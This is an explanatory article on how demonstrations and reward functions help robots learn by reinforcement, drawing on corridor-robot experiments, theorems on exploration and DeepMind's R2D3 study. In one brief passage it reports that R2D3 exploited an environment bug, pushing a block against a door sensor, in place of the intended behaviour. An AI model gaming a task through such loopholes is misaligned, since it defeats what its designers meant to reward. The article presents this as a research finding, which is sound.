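# Demonstration versus Reward Specification in Starting Robot Learning

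## What do a demonstration and a reward each tell a learning robot?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. In robotics the agent is embodied, meaning it acts through a physical or simulated body and senses the results.

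People can convey a task to a learning robot in two main ways. One is reward specification, which means writing or training the function that scores the robot's behavior. The other is demonstration, a recorded run under a teacher's control in which the robot observes the desired actions, their effects, or both. Both draw on a person who knows what the robot should do, but they supply different information, so a robot with plenty of one can still fail to learn the task because it lacks the other.

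### A robot in a corridor

In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, Smart and Kaelbling gave a real wheeled robot the task of driving to the end of a corridor. A fixed rule controlled its forward speed, fast in the middle of the corridor and slower near the walls, so the robot only had to learn how to steer.

The *state* is the robot's description of its situation at one moment. Here it is three numbers computed from a laser range-finder: the distance to the end of the corridor, the robot's position across the corridor's width, and the angle to a target point further along. The *action* is a rotation speed. The reward is 10 for reaching the end and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

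"Over time" needs a definition, because a robot that arrives eventually should do worse than one that arrives soon. The usual method is to multiply a future reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, say γ can be seen as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Smart and Kaelbling used γ = 0.99 in the corridor. The action that takes the robot over the finish is then worth 10, and the action before it 9.9. An action that begins a hundred-step drive to the end is worth about 3.7, and one that begins a two-hundred-step drive about 1.4.

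Those figures are entries in a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward obtainable from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. A good value function makes it easy to choose actions, because the robot can pick the one with the highest value even when the reward is a hundred steps away.

The robot doesn't start with these values and has to estimate them. Q-learning, the method Smart and Kaelbling used, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step the robot has four pieces of information: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then revises the estimate:

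Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket contains the reward just received plus the highest estimated value of any continuation, discounted. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the estimates sit in a table, all starting at zero, with α = 0.2 as in the corridor experiments. When the robot first reaches the end, the entry for its final action rises from 0 to 0.2 × 10 = 2. Nothing else changes. If the next run passes through the same last two states with the same actions, the entry for the second-to-last action rises to 0.2 × (0.99 × 2), or about 0.4, and the final one to 3.6. Run by run, value spreads backwards from the end of the corridor towards the start. (Real sensor readings are continuous, so Smart and Kaelbling replaced the table with a function fitted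 to the data. The logic is the same.)

A robot that always took the action with the highest current estimate would keep repeating whatever had worked first. To find reward, it also needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere and nonzero only at success or failure. Smart and Kaelbling give a second example, in which a robot must reach a target without hitting anything and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards are popular because they correspond to physical events that a sensor can detect, and because the designer can specify them without working out how to do the task.

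A *dense* reward is nonzero most of the time. For the obstacle task, Smart and Kaelbling suggest the sum of the distances to the obstacles divided by the distance to the goal, which changes with nearly every movement. The robot gets more information from each action, but the reward is harder to design because it must also rank situations that are neither success nor failure. Adding such intermediate rewards to lead an agent towards success is called reward shaping.

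### Judging an action and proposing one

A reward, whether sparse or dense, comes after the robot acts. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this as the most important difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with correct answers. A reinforcement learner is told its immediate reward and next state, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

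In the corridor, a robot that turns left and receives a reward of 0 cannot determine from that number whether turning right would have been better. A dense reward might show that the left turn was a poor choice, but the robot would still have to find an alternative itself.

A demonstration gives the robot an alternative action to try. When a person steers, the robot receives a particular command in a particular place, possibly one it would not have tried for days. The robot does not need to have succeeded before to get this information.

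The record of the driving doesn't include its purpose unless someone adds a score. If the driver drifts towards the left wall halfway along, they may be avoiding a wet patch or not paying attention, and the recorded movements could be identical. Inverse reinforcement learning methods try to infer the reward the teacher had in mind from demonstrations. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, call this an ill-defined problem, since many reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the teacher's. So a robot that only copies has no reason to prefer a shorter route than the one it saw, while a robot with a reward does, if it finds that route.

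### Three kinds of demonstration

Demonstrations differ considerably in what the learner can observe, and much of the disagreement over what they teach comes from failing to distinguish between the different kinds.

The plainest kind consists of **action labels**: a list of states, each paired with the action the teacher took there. The standard way to use it is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning of a policy that copies the demonstrated action in each state. As Burnwal and colleagues set it out, the learner adjusts its policy π to minimise the average, over all demonstrated pairs, of

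−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the teacher's action. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The formula contains neither a reward nor a next state. A cloned policy can therefore steer well without holding any estimate of where its steering leads.

Most large robot policies begin by copying demonstrations. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction, such as a request to pick up a cup, to robot movements. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), developers typically train these models on large collections of robot demonstrations to predict the recorded actions from the current images and the instruction. Burnwal and colleagues point out that copying actions requires the teacher and learner to share the same possible actions and the same physics, so a robot with a low speed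 limit can't reproduce a fast one's behaviour by repeating its commands.

An **observation-only demonstration** does the reverse, showing the sequence of resulting states but not the actions that caused them. A robot gets this kind of demonstration from watching another agent. For example, a ceiling camera that filmed a different robot driving down the corridor would record its positions and headings but not its steering commands. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) defines the aim as having the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator, rather than taking exactly the same actions. The method therefore uses a cost for each pair of successive states instead of a cost for each state and action.

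The learner must then find its own way of producing those effects. It can use an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action needed to get from one state to the next. In the corridor this is nearly trivial, because the learner can calculate the rotation speed from the change in heading from one moment to the next. It is much harder when the demonstrator is a person with five fingers and the learner has a two-jawed gripper. *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on teaching robots assembly work, notes that passive observation requires a complex mapping between the observed motion and the robot's own actions. People accept this difficulty because recordings of human activity are far easier to gather than recordings of robots. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also describes an intermediate option, in which people carry handheld grippers into ordinary homes and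 workplaces. These devices record how the gripper moved but nothing about the joints of any robot arm.

In a **steered run**, a person drives the learner's own body while the learner records the actions, their effects and, if a reward function is running, the rewards. Smart and Kaelbling did this with a joystick. The learning system had no control over the robot and only observed the states, actions and rewards that the driving produced. Each step of such a run yields a state, an action, a reward and a next state, which are the inputs to the Q-learning update.

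That update does not depend on who chose the action. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means that, given enough varied experience, the policy it converges to does not depend on which policy generated the data. When the driver reaches the end of the corridor, the reward of 10 updates the robot's estimates just as it would if the robot had got there alone.

Besides using a joystick, a teacher can guide the robot's arm by hand while the motors cancel its weight, which is called kinesthetic teaching, or make gestures that a camera translates into robot movements. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach three tasks in all three ways, then had the robot replay the recordings. Demonstrating how to wrap a cable round a fixture took about 24 seconds with hand guidance and over a minute with a joystick or gestures. But on simple peg picking, 99%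 of replays of joystick demonstrations succeeded, against 88% for hand-guided ones. Cable wrapping succeeded only 49% to 58% of the time, depending on the method.

The study tested replay under the demonstrated conditions, not learning, so it can't show which method produces the best training data. It does show that a robot can't yet reliably complete a task by replaying a recording made on its own body, even in the situation where the teacher made it. These recordings are also the most expensive kind to collect because, as Ye and colleagues note, every hour requires hardware, an operator and a reset of the scene.

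Steered runs and observation-only demonstrations both show the learner the results of the desired behaviour. From the ceiling camera, it can learn that a robot in the middle of the corridor, pointing straight ahead, soon reaches the end. From a steered run, it can also learn what each command did in the place where it was given. A list of action labels alone does not include any results.

The boundary between what a demonstration and a reward tell a robot depends on the learning method as much as on the recording. Developers often collect data for vision-language-action models by steering real robots, so the recordings include the consequences of the robots' actions. Behaviour cloning does not use this information, but another method could.

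### Two meanings of "bootstrapping"

The word *bootstrapping* is often used in this field with two unrelated meanings. In the theory of reinforcement learning, it means updating one estimate from another. The Q-learning rule does this when it uses the estimate max Q(s′, a′) to update Q(s, a). In the corridor, the value of the second-to-last action rose by 0.4 this way, based on an estimate of 2 when the true value was 10.

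The other meaning of "bootstrapping", closer to everyday English, is giving a learner enough initial success for its own trial and error to take over. Smart and Kaelbling use it when they describe example drives as a way to bootstrap information into the value function. This meaning is still in use. *VLA-Precision* (2026), on improving vision-language-action models through practice on real robots, cites a paper from the same year titled "RL Token: Bootstrapping online RL with vision-language-action models". The phrase "bootstrapping a robot with demonstrations" also uses this second meaning, although the learner may well be bootstrapping in the first sense at the same time.

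### Search, reward design and autonomy

The difference between proposing an action and judging one raises three questions. The first is how much searching a demonstration saves, and on which tasks the robot would never learn without that saving. In the corridor, Q-learning has no value to pass backwards until the robot has reached the end at least once, and a steered run can get it there.

The second question is whether a designer could get the same benefit from a better reward. A dense reward also helps a robot that would otherwise wander, and it doesn't need a person to drive the robot. But it changes what the robot maximises, whereas a demonstration can leave that goal alone and change only the robot's experience or starting policy.

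The third question is how human help during training affects a claim that the robot is competent on its own. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as the extent to which task execution, recovery and continued operation depend on human assistance. It counts the human effort needed to acquire a capability separately, under efficiency. A robot that needed a thousand human-steered runs to learn a task but needs no help now could therefore score as fully autonomous, though inefficient to train. That seems reasonable for someone buying the robot. It is less clear that the score is evidence the robot could master the next task alone, since the demonstrations, the designed reward, the convenient starting positions and the person who reset the scene after each failure may all have contributed to its learning the first one.

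## Why can a correct reward fail to teach anything, and what does one demonstration change?

Until the corridor robot reaches the end for the first time, every reward it has received is 0, and so is every entry in its table of values. The Q-learning rule then gives

(1 − α) · 0 + α · [ 0 + γ · 0 ] = 0

and the entry stays where it was. A million failed drives would leave the table just as blank, and the robot would start the next one with no more reason to turn left than right. The reward isn't at fault, since it describes the task exactly. Paying 1,000 instead of 10 at the end of the corridor would change nothing, because the robot has never been there to collect it.

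Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table, stall for a similar reason. They raise or lower the probability of the actions in a run according to the reward the run earned, so when every run earns 0, every adjustment is 0.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately produced this stall in a small language model instead of a robot. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and only a correct answer earned a reward. It never gave a correct answer under any of the four training methods tested, three of which were designed for scarce rewards. Two of the four were meant to provide denser feedback by scoring intermediate steps, but they scored each step by how much it changed the chance of eventual success. Because no attempt succeeded, every step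 scored 0.

The model did learn the task when Prakash and Buvanesh kept the same learning algorithm but mixed in an equal share of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which it could sometimes solve. Easier graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, didn't help. They chose not to train the model on worked solutions, so the experiment can't show what a demonstration would have done.

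A measured success rate of 0% isn't always a true zero. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on a task where its success rate started at 0%. The arm's policy was a vision-language-action model, which doesn't start from random movements. Within 160 runs the arm reached 22% with GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, so some of its practice runs must have succeeded. It reached 56% when the researchers also gave it credit for whatever its failed runs had achieved, such as putting the wrong object in the bowl.

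A robot that has never succeeded can still record where each action led and which sequences it has tried. How much that record helps depends on how many sequences remain untried.

### Twenty choices

Suppose a robot must choose to go left or right 20 times in a row. Exactly one sequence of choices is correct and earns a reward of 1 at the end. Every other sequence earns 0. Each run takes 30 seconds.

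There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences, and trying them all takes about 364 days. A robot that never repeats a sequence will need 182 days on average to find the correct one. A robot that guesses at random, and so may repeat sequences, has a 37% chance of having found nothing after the full 364 days. A run with 19 correct choices scores the same 0 as a run with none, so the score doesn't show whether the robot is getting close.

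Now suppose the robot has watched one successful run and remembers its 20 states, one after each choice. It saw no actions and received no reward. At the first step, the robot goes left and checks whether it reaches the first state it remembers. If it does, left was correct. If not, it should have gone right, because there are only two options. On the next run, the robot repeats the action it now knows and tests one for the second step, and so on.

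The robot needs at most 20 tries to work out the whole sequence, which takes about 10 minutes. If all its first guesses are wrong, it collects the reward on the 21st run. With average luck it needs about 11 runs in all, because after a correct guess it can continue to the next step without starting again.

The demonstration helps so much because it splits one large search into 20 small ones, so the options add up (2 + 2 + 2 and so on) instead of multiplying (2 × 2 × 2 and so on). Picking one sequence out of 2^20 takes 20 yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits of information. Comparing a state with the demonstrated one supplies a full bit. A first attempt that relies on the reward alone supplies only about 0.00002 bits on average, because it will almost certainly fail and the robot could have predicted that. A reward that marked each choice right or wrong would split the search just as well, but someone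 would have to know the correct choices to write it.

The difficulty comes from how few sequences earn the reward, rather than from the delay until after the robot's 20th choice. If half of all sequences earned it, the robot would usually find one within two or three tries, however late the reward came. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the effects of rarity and delay in a mathematical model of an agent learning to reach a target. When the target was small, learning time grew exponentially with how far the agent initially missed. The number of steps before the reward made no real difference to how soon the agent learned to hit the target, and only added a later phase in which the agent straightened its path.

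For an agent that starts far from the target, the learning time in this model grows roughly as

e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the initial miss, measured in units that combine the target's size with the spread of the agent's exploration. Going from d = 4 to d = 6 makes learning nearly 10,000 times slower. The model contains no demonstrations, but it suggests how much one could save by bringing the first attempts a little closer.

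Extra steps are harmless in Vastola and Rajan's model because many combinations of movements end at the same point. In the 20-choice task, only one combination works, and each added choice halves the share of sequences that succeed. In both cases, the difficulty comes from how few of the agent's possible behaviors earn a reward.

### The theorem behind the example

The 20-choice task is a simplified case of a result that Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*. Their Proposition 4.1 covers a family of tree-shaped tasks. The robot starts at the root and goes left or right at every branching point. The tree has H levels, counting the root, and 2^H − 1 states. Only the states on the last level, called leaves, carry a cost (a reward with the sign reversed), which the robot tries to keep low. The cost is noisy, so two visits to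 the same leaf can give different numbers. With 20 choices, H is 21 and there are 2^20 leaves.

The proposition makes two claims about how many runs, or trajectories, a learner needs:

- **From costs alone**, any learner needs a number of runs of order 2^H/ε². With fewer, there are trees on which its chance of producing a policy within ε of the best one is at most 2/3.
- **After one observation-only demonstration** by an optimal expert, there is a procedure that finds the best policy with certainty in a number of runs of order H.

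"Of order" means up to a constant factor. Sun and colleagues prove the lower bound using slot machines. A player faces a row of K machines with different average payouts and wants to find the best one, which is better than all the others by ε. Pulling one lever reveals nothing about the other machines, so the player has to try a large share of them, which is why the bound grows with K. The payouts are also noisy. Averaging n pulls shrinks the error only in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² pulls per machine. A known result combines these two effects. For any strategy that makes fewer than K/(72ε²) pulls, there is a row of machines on which the player picks wrongly at least a third of the time.

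Any such row of machines can become a tree, with one machine at each leaf and one run down the tree for each pull. A learner that found the best leaf quickly would therefore also find the best machine quickly, which contradicts the known result. The states along the way don't help, because passing through them costs nothing and gives no hint of what lies below. (The proof counts the leaves as 2^(H−1) in one place and 2^H − 1 in another, but a factor of two doesn't affect the order.)

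For a tree with 2^20 leaves whose best leaf is better than the others by 0.1, on a scale where costs run from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 1.46 million runs. At 30 seconds each, those runs would take 506 days. If the best leaf is better by only 0.01, the runs would take about 138 years.

After a demonstration, the robot searches much as it did in the 20-choice example. At each level it tries left, resets, tries right, and keeps whichever action led to the state the expert reached. That takes two runs per level, or 2(H − 1) in total, which is 40 runs for 20 choices. The earlier example needed only 20 runs because when one action leads to a different state from the expert's, the other must be correct.

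This procedure never uses the costs. The robot retraces the expert's path, and the proof's guarantee depends on the assumption that this path is the best one. If the expert had ended at the tenth-best leaf, the robot would have too, and it would need the costs to find out that better leaves exist.

### What the theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the trees are built to be hard, and note that this is standard when proving such lower bounds. In the tree, one leaf gives no information about its neighbour, whereas a robot that almost grasps a cup has usually learned something about grasping it. Learners can exploit that kind of structure, as in *DISCOVER* (2025), where an agent sets itself easier goals on the way to a hard one and the bound on its search grows only linearly with the distance to the final goal. No such method can beat the lower bound on the trees, so its advantage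 must come from what the agent can learn about far goals from near ones. The proposition therefore shows that a demonstration can save an exponential amount of search, but not that it usually does.

The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real grippers slip, so the same action can have different results. Suppose each action in the 20-choice task has a 5% chance of sending the robot the other way. A mismatch then suggests that the action was wrong but doesn't prove it, and many runs leave the demonstrated path before they reach the step under test. If the demonstration itself went as intended, getting five usable tests for every step takes about 170 runs, or roughly an hour and a half. That is much longer than 10 minutes but far less than a year, so the demonstration still saves most of the time when there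 is a moderate amount of noise.

The hardest assumption to meet on a real robot is probably that the learner recognises the states it was shown. This is trivial in a tree with numbered states, but a camera almost never records the same image twice. Sun and colleagues prove that exact matching fails when the number of possible observations is very large. A modest sample from the expert and one from a learner that behaves identically will then almost certainly share no observations, so exact matching rates a perfect copy as poorly as a bad one.

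Their remedy is to compare observations using a limited set of functions that treat similar observations alike. Their algorithm, FAIL, learns a policy for each time step in turn, choosing one whose results are hard to distinguish from the expert's using these functions. The number of runs it needs doesn't depend on how many distinct observations there are, though its guarantee includes an error that grows when the functions suit the task poorly. On two simulated reaching tasks with sparse rewards, FAIL clearly beat an older imitation method they adapted to work without actions. Its advantage shrank on longer tasks.

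The robot must also be able to produce the states it saw, which a teacher with a different body may make impossible.

### Experts who answer questions

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017), an earlier paper by Sun and other co-authors, showed an exponential gap on the same kind of tree, but with a much more helpful expert. The learner could ask about any state it reached, and the expert would give the total future cost of going left and of going right. The answer at the root rules out half the tree, and each later answer rules out half of what remains.

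The paper measures *regret*, which is how much worse a learner does in total over N runs than if it had acted optimally from the start. On a tree with S states, any learner without the expert has a regret of at least order √(S·N). A learner that gets exact answers from the expert can keep its regret within order ln S. For the 20-choice tree, √S is about 1,450 and ln S is about 15. The gap remains exponential in the depth of the tree when the expert's answers are noisy but right on average. For discrete tasks in general, however, the paper derives only a polynomial advantage.

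Few human teachers could do this, because they would have to assign a numerical value to both options in every situation the robot reached, including ones they would never have entered themselves. Under the 2019 theorem, the expert only has to perform the task once.

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* also includes a small experiment on a simulated Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. With runs limited to 200 steps, a randomly initialised policy was unlikely to collect any reward, and reward-only methods failed to improve in 6 of 10 trials. The learner that could consult a trained neural network as its expert ended up 5.8% better than that expert.

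Good perception isn't always enough to avoid these results, even though a robot with the right features could generalise from a few states to many. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that, on some tasks with good features, a learner that searches for a policy directly still needs exponentially many runs unless it can observe an expert.

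A more recent result concerns computing time rather than the number of runs. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, studied tasks in which a rich observation, such as an image, hides a simple underlying state. A moderate number of runs is enough to learn these tasks, but the computing time can be prohibitive. Under the cryptographic assumption that a certain noisy code is hard to break, they constructed tasks in which exploring takes far more computation than learning to predict a quantity from labelled examples. They also showed that even a perfect solver for the prediction problem wouldn't make learning from rewards efficient.

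Golowich and colleagues compare exploration with prediction rather than with learning from demonstrations, but their result is still relevant because behaviour cloning is a prediction problem. It makes it plausible that copying can be easy where exploring is hard, though they don't prove that a demonstration removes the difficulty.

### Billions of steps without a reward

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), in which Gulcehre, Le Paine and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent saw the world through a first-person camera and chose among 46 actions. In the Baseball task, it had to find a bat, pick it up, knock a ball off a pedestal, pick up the ball, touch it to a sensor to open a door, walk through and collect a large apple. In seven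 of the eight tasks, the only positive reward came at the end, so an ordinary learner, as Gulcehre and colleagues put it, "must first solve the task inadvertently".

Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task in total, using a keyboard and mouse. Starting positions, colours and layouts changed from run to run, so replaying a recording wouldn't work. The researchers then compared four agents:

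| Agent | Learned from | Tasks learned, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | its own experience | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | demonstrations | 0 |
| DQfD | both, without memory of earlier observations | 0 |
| R2D3 | both, with memory | 6 |

Apart from behaviour cloning, which involves no practice, each agent trained for at least 10 billion steps per task, spread over 256 parallel copies. At ten steps a second, 10 billion steps would take a single real robot almost 32 years. R2D2, which was among the strongest methods of its day on other benchmarks, never received a positive reward on any task. R2D3 is the same agent with demonstrations added.

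Demonstrations alone weren't enough either. The cloned policies failed, and so did DQfD, which learned from the same demonstrations and from practice but had no memory of recent observations. R2D3 matched or beat the human demonstrators on four tasks. On another, the demonstrators had stacked two blocks to keep a door sensor pressed. R2D3 found a bug they hadn't shown it, which let it keep the door open without stacking by pushing a block against the sensor in a precise way.

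Even before the agents had earned any reward, the demonstrations changed where they searched, as in the tree. After half a billion steps of Baseball, none of the agents collected any reward in 200 test runs, but the R2D3 agents were already picking up and raising the bat, while the R2D2 agents rarely touched it. By 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents were succeeding on almost every run. In another task, which involved pushing a block of the right colour onto a sensor, R2D2 wandered around the room at random, while R2D3 spent its time near the blocks and moved them more often.

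The savings were much less clear-cut than in the tree, though. On the block-pushing task, R2D3 began to learn from reward only after about 20 billion steps, even with 100 demonstrations. It worked from images, in a room that was different every time, so it couldn't check its position against a list of known states. Smart and Kaelbling had a person control their robot with a joystick to shorten the wait for the first reward. Theirs was a real robot, which could never have practised for as long as R2D3 did.

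Agents have since learned most of these tasks without demonstrations. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) added a curiosity reward for reaching situations that the agent failed to predict. A single agent trained on all eight tasks did well on five and beat the human scores on four. One of those was Throw Across, which R2D3 had failed to learn even with 100 demonstrations. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) used a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations and reported better-than-human results on six of the eight tasks, including the block-pushing task.

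The 2019 study therefore shows only that the reward-only methods of the time failed on such tasks, not that the tasks require demonstrations. Both later agents still needed more than the task's own reward to reach their first success, and the 2022 agent used about 10 billion frames of simulated experience. Simulation has become much faster since then, but some researchers still use demonstrations to reach a first success. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a method for high-speed simulation, uses a sparse reward and assumes that demonstrations are available to make exploration easier.

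## How do learning algorithms use demonstrations as a starting point?

A learning algorithm can use a recorded demonstration to fill in the value function, store it among the robot's own experiences, copy it to get a first policy, or start practice from positions in it. Many systems combine two or three of these methods, but each method places different demands on the recording and the robot.

### Filling in the value function while a teacher drives

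Smart and Kaelbling split learning into two phases. In the first phase, a simple program or a person with a joystick steers the robot. The learning system observes each step and applies the Q-learning update to it.

In phase two, the robot chooses its own actions. It usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, and about one time in five it adds a small random change to that action to explore. The update is the same as in phase one.

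The order of the updates matters when the reward comes at the end. If the learner updated its table in the order in which the robot drove, each run would carry value back by only one step, so a 100-step corridor would need about 100 runs before the first state had any value. Smart (2002), whose doctoral thesis *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* describes these experiments in more detail, stored each run and applied its updates in reverse once a reward arrived, so that one run carried some value all the way back. That value is small at first, since with a learning rate of 0.2 each table entry gets about a fifth of the entry after it, but even a small value is enough to rank the tried action above alternatives that are still at 0.

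The programmer decided in advance when phase one would end. Smart had no good test for whether the estimates were ready, because nobody knew the correct values to compare them with. Comparing the robot's choices of action with the driver's wouldn't have helped either, because the driver might have been bad at the task.

In the first corridor experiment, a program that took a few minutes to write drove the robot. It turned the robot towards a point further down the corridor, at a speed proportional to the angle to that point. The researchers changed the constant of proportionality from run to run. With a fixed constant, the robot would always have turned at the same speed for a given angle, and the learner would have had no evidence about the effects of other speeds.

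The program took 110 steps on average to reach the end, and 92 at best. After observing five of the program's runs, the robot averaged fewer than 92 steps in a test where it steered itself. After 30 example runs and 35 practice runs, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best that one of the researchers could do with a joystick, about 72 steps.

In a second, longer corridor, a person deliberately drove ten example runs badly, weaving and making wrong turns. These runs averaged 189 steps, compared with 105 for careful driving, and the shortest took 154. The robot again ended up taking about as many steps as careful driving did.

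A robot that copied those runs would have learned to weave. Smart and Kaelbling stress that they were "not trying to learn the trajectories" and used them only as experience. This can work because the maximum in the Q-learning update values an action by the best continuation known from the next state, even if the driver chose a different one. If one run wastes time near the start and another near the end, the learner can combine the good half of each.

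Bad driving even had an advantage, because it showed the learner more of the corridor and more of the possible actions. Smart thinks this is why 10 human-driven runs were enough, compared with the 30 the program had supplied. In both corridors, the robot got slightly worse just after it took over the steering, probably because it entered situations the examples hadn't covered. It recovered with further practice.

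The obstacle task was harder because an open floor has no corridor walls to keep a robot roughly on course, so a robot that narrowly misses its target may never come back. The robot drove at 10 centimetres a second towards a target about three metres away, with one obstacle in between. After ten joystick examples, it couldn't reach the target from any of ten test positions. After 15, it succeeded from two, and it then quickly learned to succeed from all ten. Smart's explanation for the slow start is that the robot soon learned to swerve away from the obstacle, because the penalty was close by, but the value of the target hadn't yet spread back far enough to show which way to turn afterwards.

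Each task took about two hours of real training in total. On both, the final policy was significantly better than every example run.

### How long would the robot have needed without examples?

Smart and Kaelbling tested the robot without examples only in simulation, measuring how long random steering would take to reach the first reward. In the corridor, the fastest setting took slightly over two hours, about as long as all of the real robot's training.

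For the obstacle task, they removed the obstacle, pointed the simulated robot straight at the target and gave it up to a week:

| Starting distance | Runs that reached the target within a week | Average time for those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 46.2% | 2.0 hours |
| 2 metres | 25.0% | 6.2 hours |
| 3 metres | 18.7% | 6.5 hours |

On the same task without an obstacle, five joystick runs were enough for the real robot to reach the target from every test position.

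The comparison probably exaggerates how hard the search was. A simulated run ended only when the robot reached the target or a week had passed, so a robot that missed kept driving, for up to 60 kilometres at the real robot's speed. In real training, someone would have brought it back after each miss, giving it many more chances near the target. The result also depended on how the simulated robot chose its random turns. When Smart drew rotation speeds evenly from the whole range instead of from a bell curve centred on zero, 28.6% of runs from 3 metres succeeded. However, the simulation also made success easier by leaving out the obstacle and starting the robot facing the right way.

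Smart also tested a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Random driving reached the top in about a quarter of test runs, so a learner could find the reward by itself. A learner given ten human examples did clearly better at first, but one without examples had caught up by about the 300th practice run, so the examples sped up learning but weren't necessary for success.

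Even with examples and extended training, the real robot never reached the target when there were two obstacles. Smart suspected that the larger state description, which had six numbers instead of four, needed more example data than a person could reasonably supply.

### Earlier lessons from Lin and Schaal

In 1992, Lin used teaching to speed up a reinforcement learner on a real robot. According to Smart, a programmer put Lin's lessons together by hand, using knowledge of how the robot moved and what was important for it to learn. This was feasible because the robot had a fairly small set of discrete states and actions. But if the programmer was wrong about a sensor, the lesson was wrong too. Smart and Kaelbling avoided this problem by having the robot record its own sensor readings while it was being driven.

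Schaal (1997), in *Learning From Demonstration*, got a much less encouraging result from using demonstrations to initialize a value function. The task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and balance it, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. A teacher supplied five successful runs, which Schaal used to initialize the value function, the policy or a model of how the pendulum moves, separately and in combination.

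Starting with a value function brought no real benefit. An initial policy let the learner swing the pendulum up straight away, but learning to balance it took as long as it did for a learner starting from scratch. Schaal's explanation is that an accurate value function requires dense exploration of the whole range of states, and a few demonstrations cover very little of that range.

The model became useful when Schaal had the learner practise in it, running five imaginary trials after each real one. With a model learned from the demonstrations, the learner could swing the pendulum up and balance it within two or three real trials. A model is easier to learn than a value function because each recorded step is a complete training example, consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.

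Schaal also tried this on a real robot arm that had to balance a pole. A person balanced the pole for 30 seconds in front of two cameras, and the robot then learned to do it in a single trial. Without the demonstration, it needed 10 to 20 trials. The cameras couldn't record the person's muscle commands, so Schaal used the hand's acceleration, which they could measure, as the action.

Different rewards may help explain the different results from the pendulum and the wheeled robot. Schaal's learner received a reward at every moment based on how far the pendulum was from upright, so it had no wait for a first reward that a demonstration could shorten. Smart and Kaelbling's robot received no reward until it reached the end of the corridor or the target, or hit something. Without examples, it would have spent most of its learning time waiting for a reward.

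### Calculating the values in advance

Even with reversed updates, Smart's learner needed repeated experience before its values came close to the right size. Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, calculate them before practice begins. If a successful demonstration passes through states s₀ to s_T and earns a reward of 1 at the end, the value of the state at step t, and of the action taken there, starts at

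Q(s_t, a_t) = γ^(T − t)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first state of a 100-step demonstration immediately gets a value of 0.37. Ordinary Q-learning then updates the values. If the teacher took a detour, the calculated value will be too low, because a faster route would be worth more. The learner can raise the value when it finds such a route.

The discount factor matters a great deal here. With γ = 0.95, the first state of the same demonstration would have a value of only about 0.006, which a learner could easily fail to distinguish from the random outputs of an untrained neural network.

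Basiri Azad and Boedecker first tested this with a table of values, on a grid where the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Before any practice, an agent with an empty table chose something other than the best action about 75% of the time. Filling in values from one demonstration lowered this to 59%, 26% and 38% on three maps of increasing difficulty, even though the agent still acted at random a fifth of the time.

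A neural network trained on high values only along a few successful runs may also predict high values for untried actions, which sends the robot away from the demonstrated route. Once practice begins, many experiences with zero reward can also overwrite the values the network learned. Basiri Azad and Boedecker addressed the first problem by having the network choose among fixed bins of possible values, and the second by continuing to train it on a separate store of demonstrations.

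With these changes, the learner mastered two simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, using sparse rewards and ten demonstrations. Even one demonstration was enough. A standard algorithm without demonstrations failed on both tasks. However, the tasks were fairly simple, the experiments used only three random seeds, and the demonstrations came from agents already trained with dense rewards.

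### Mixing demonstrations into the replay memory

Many learning algorithms keep a *replay memory*, a store of past steps that they draw from repeatedly. Each entry consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A demonstration recorded on the robot's own body has the same format, so a programmer can add it directly to the memory.

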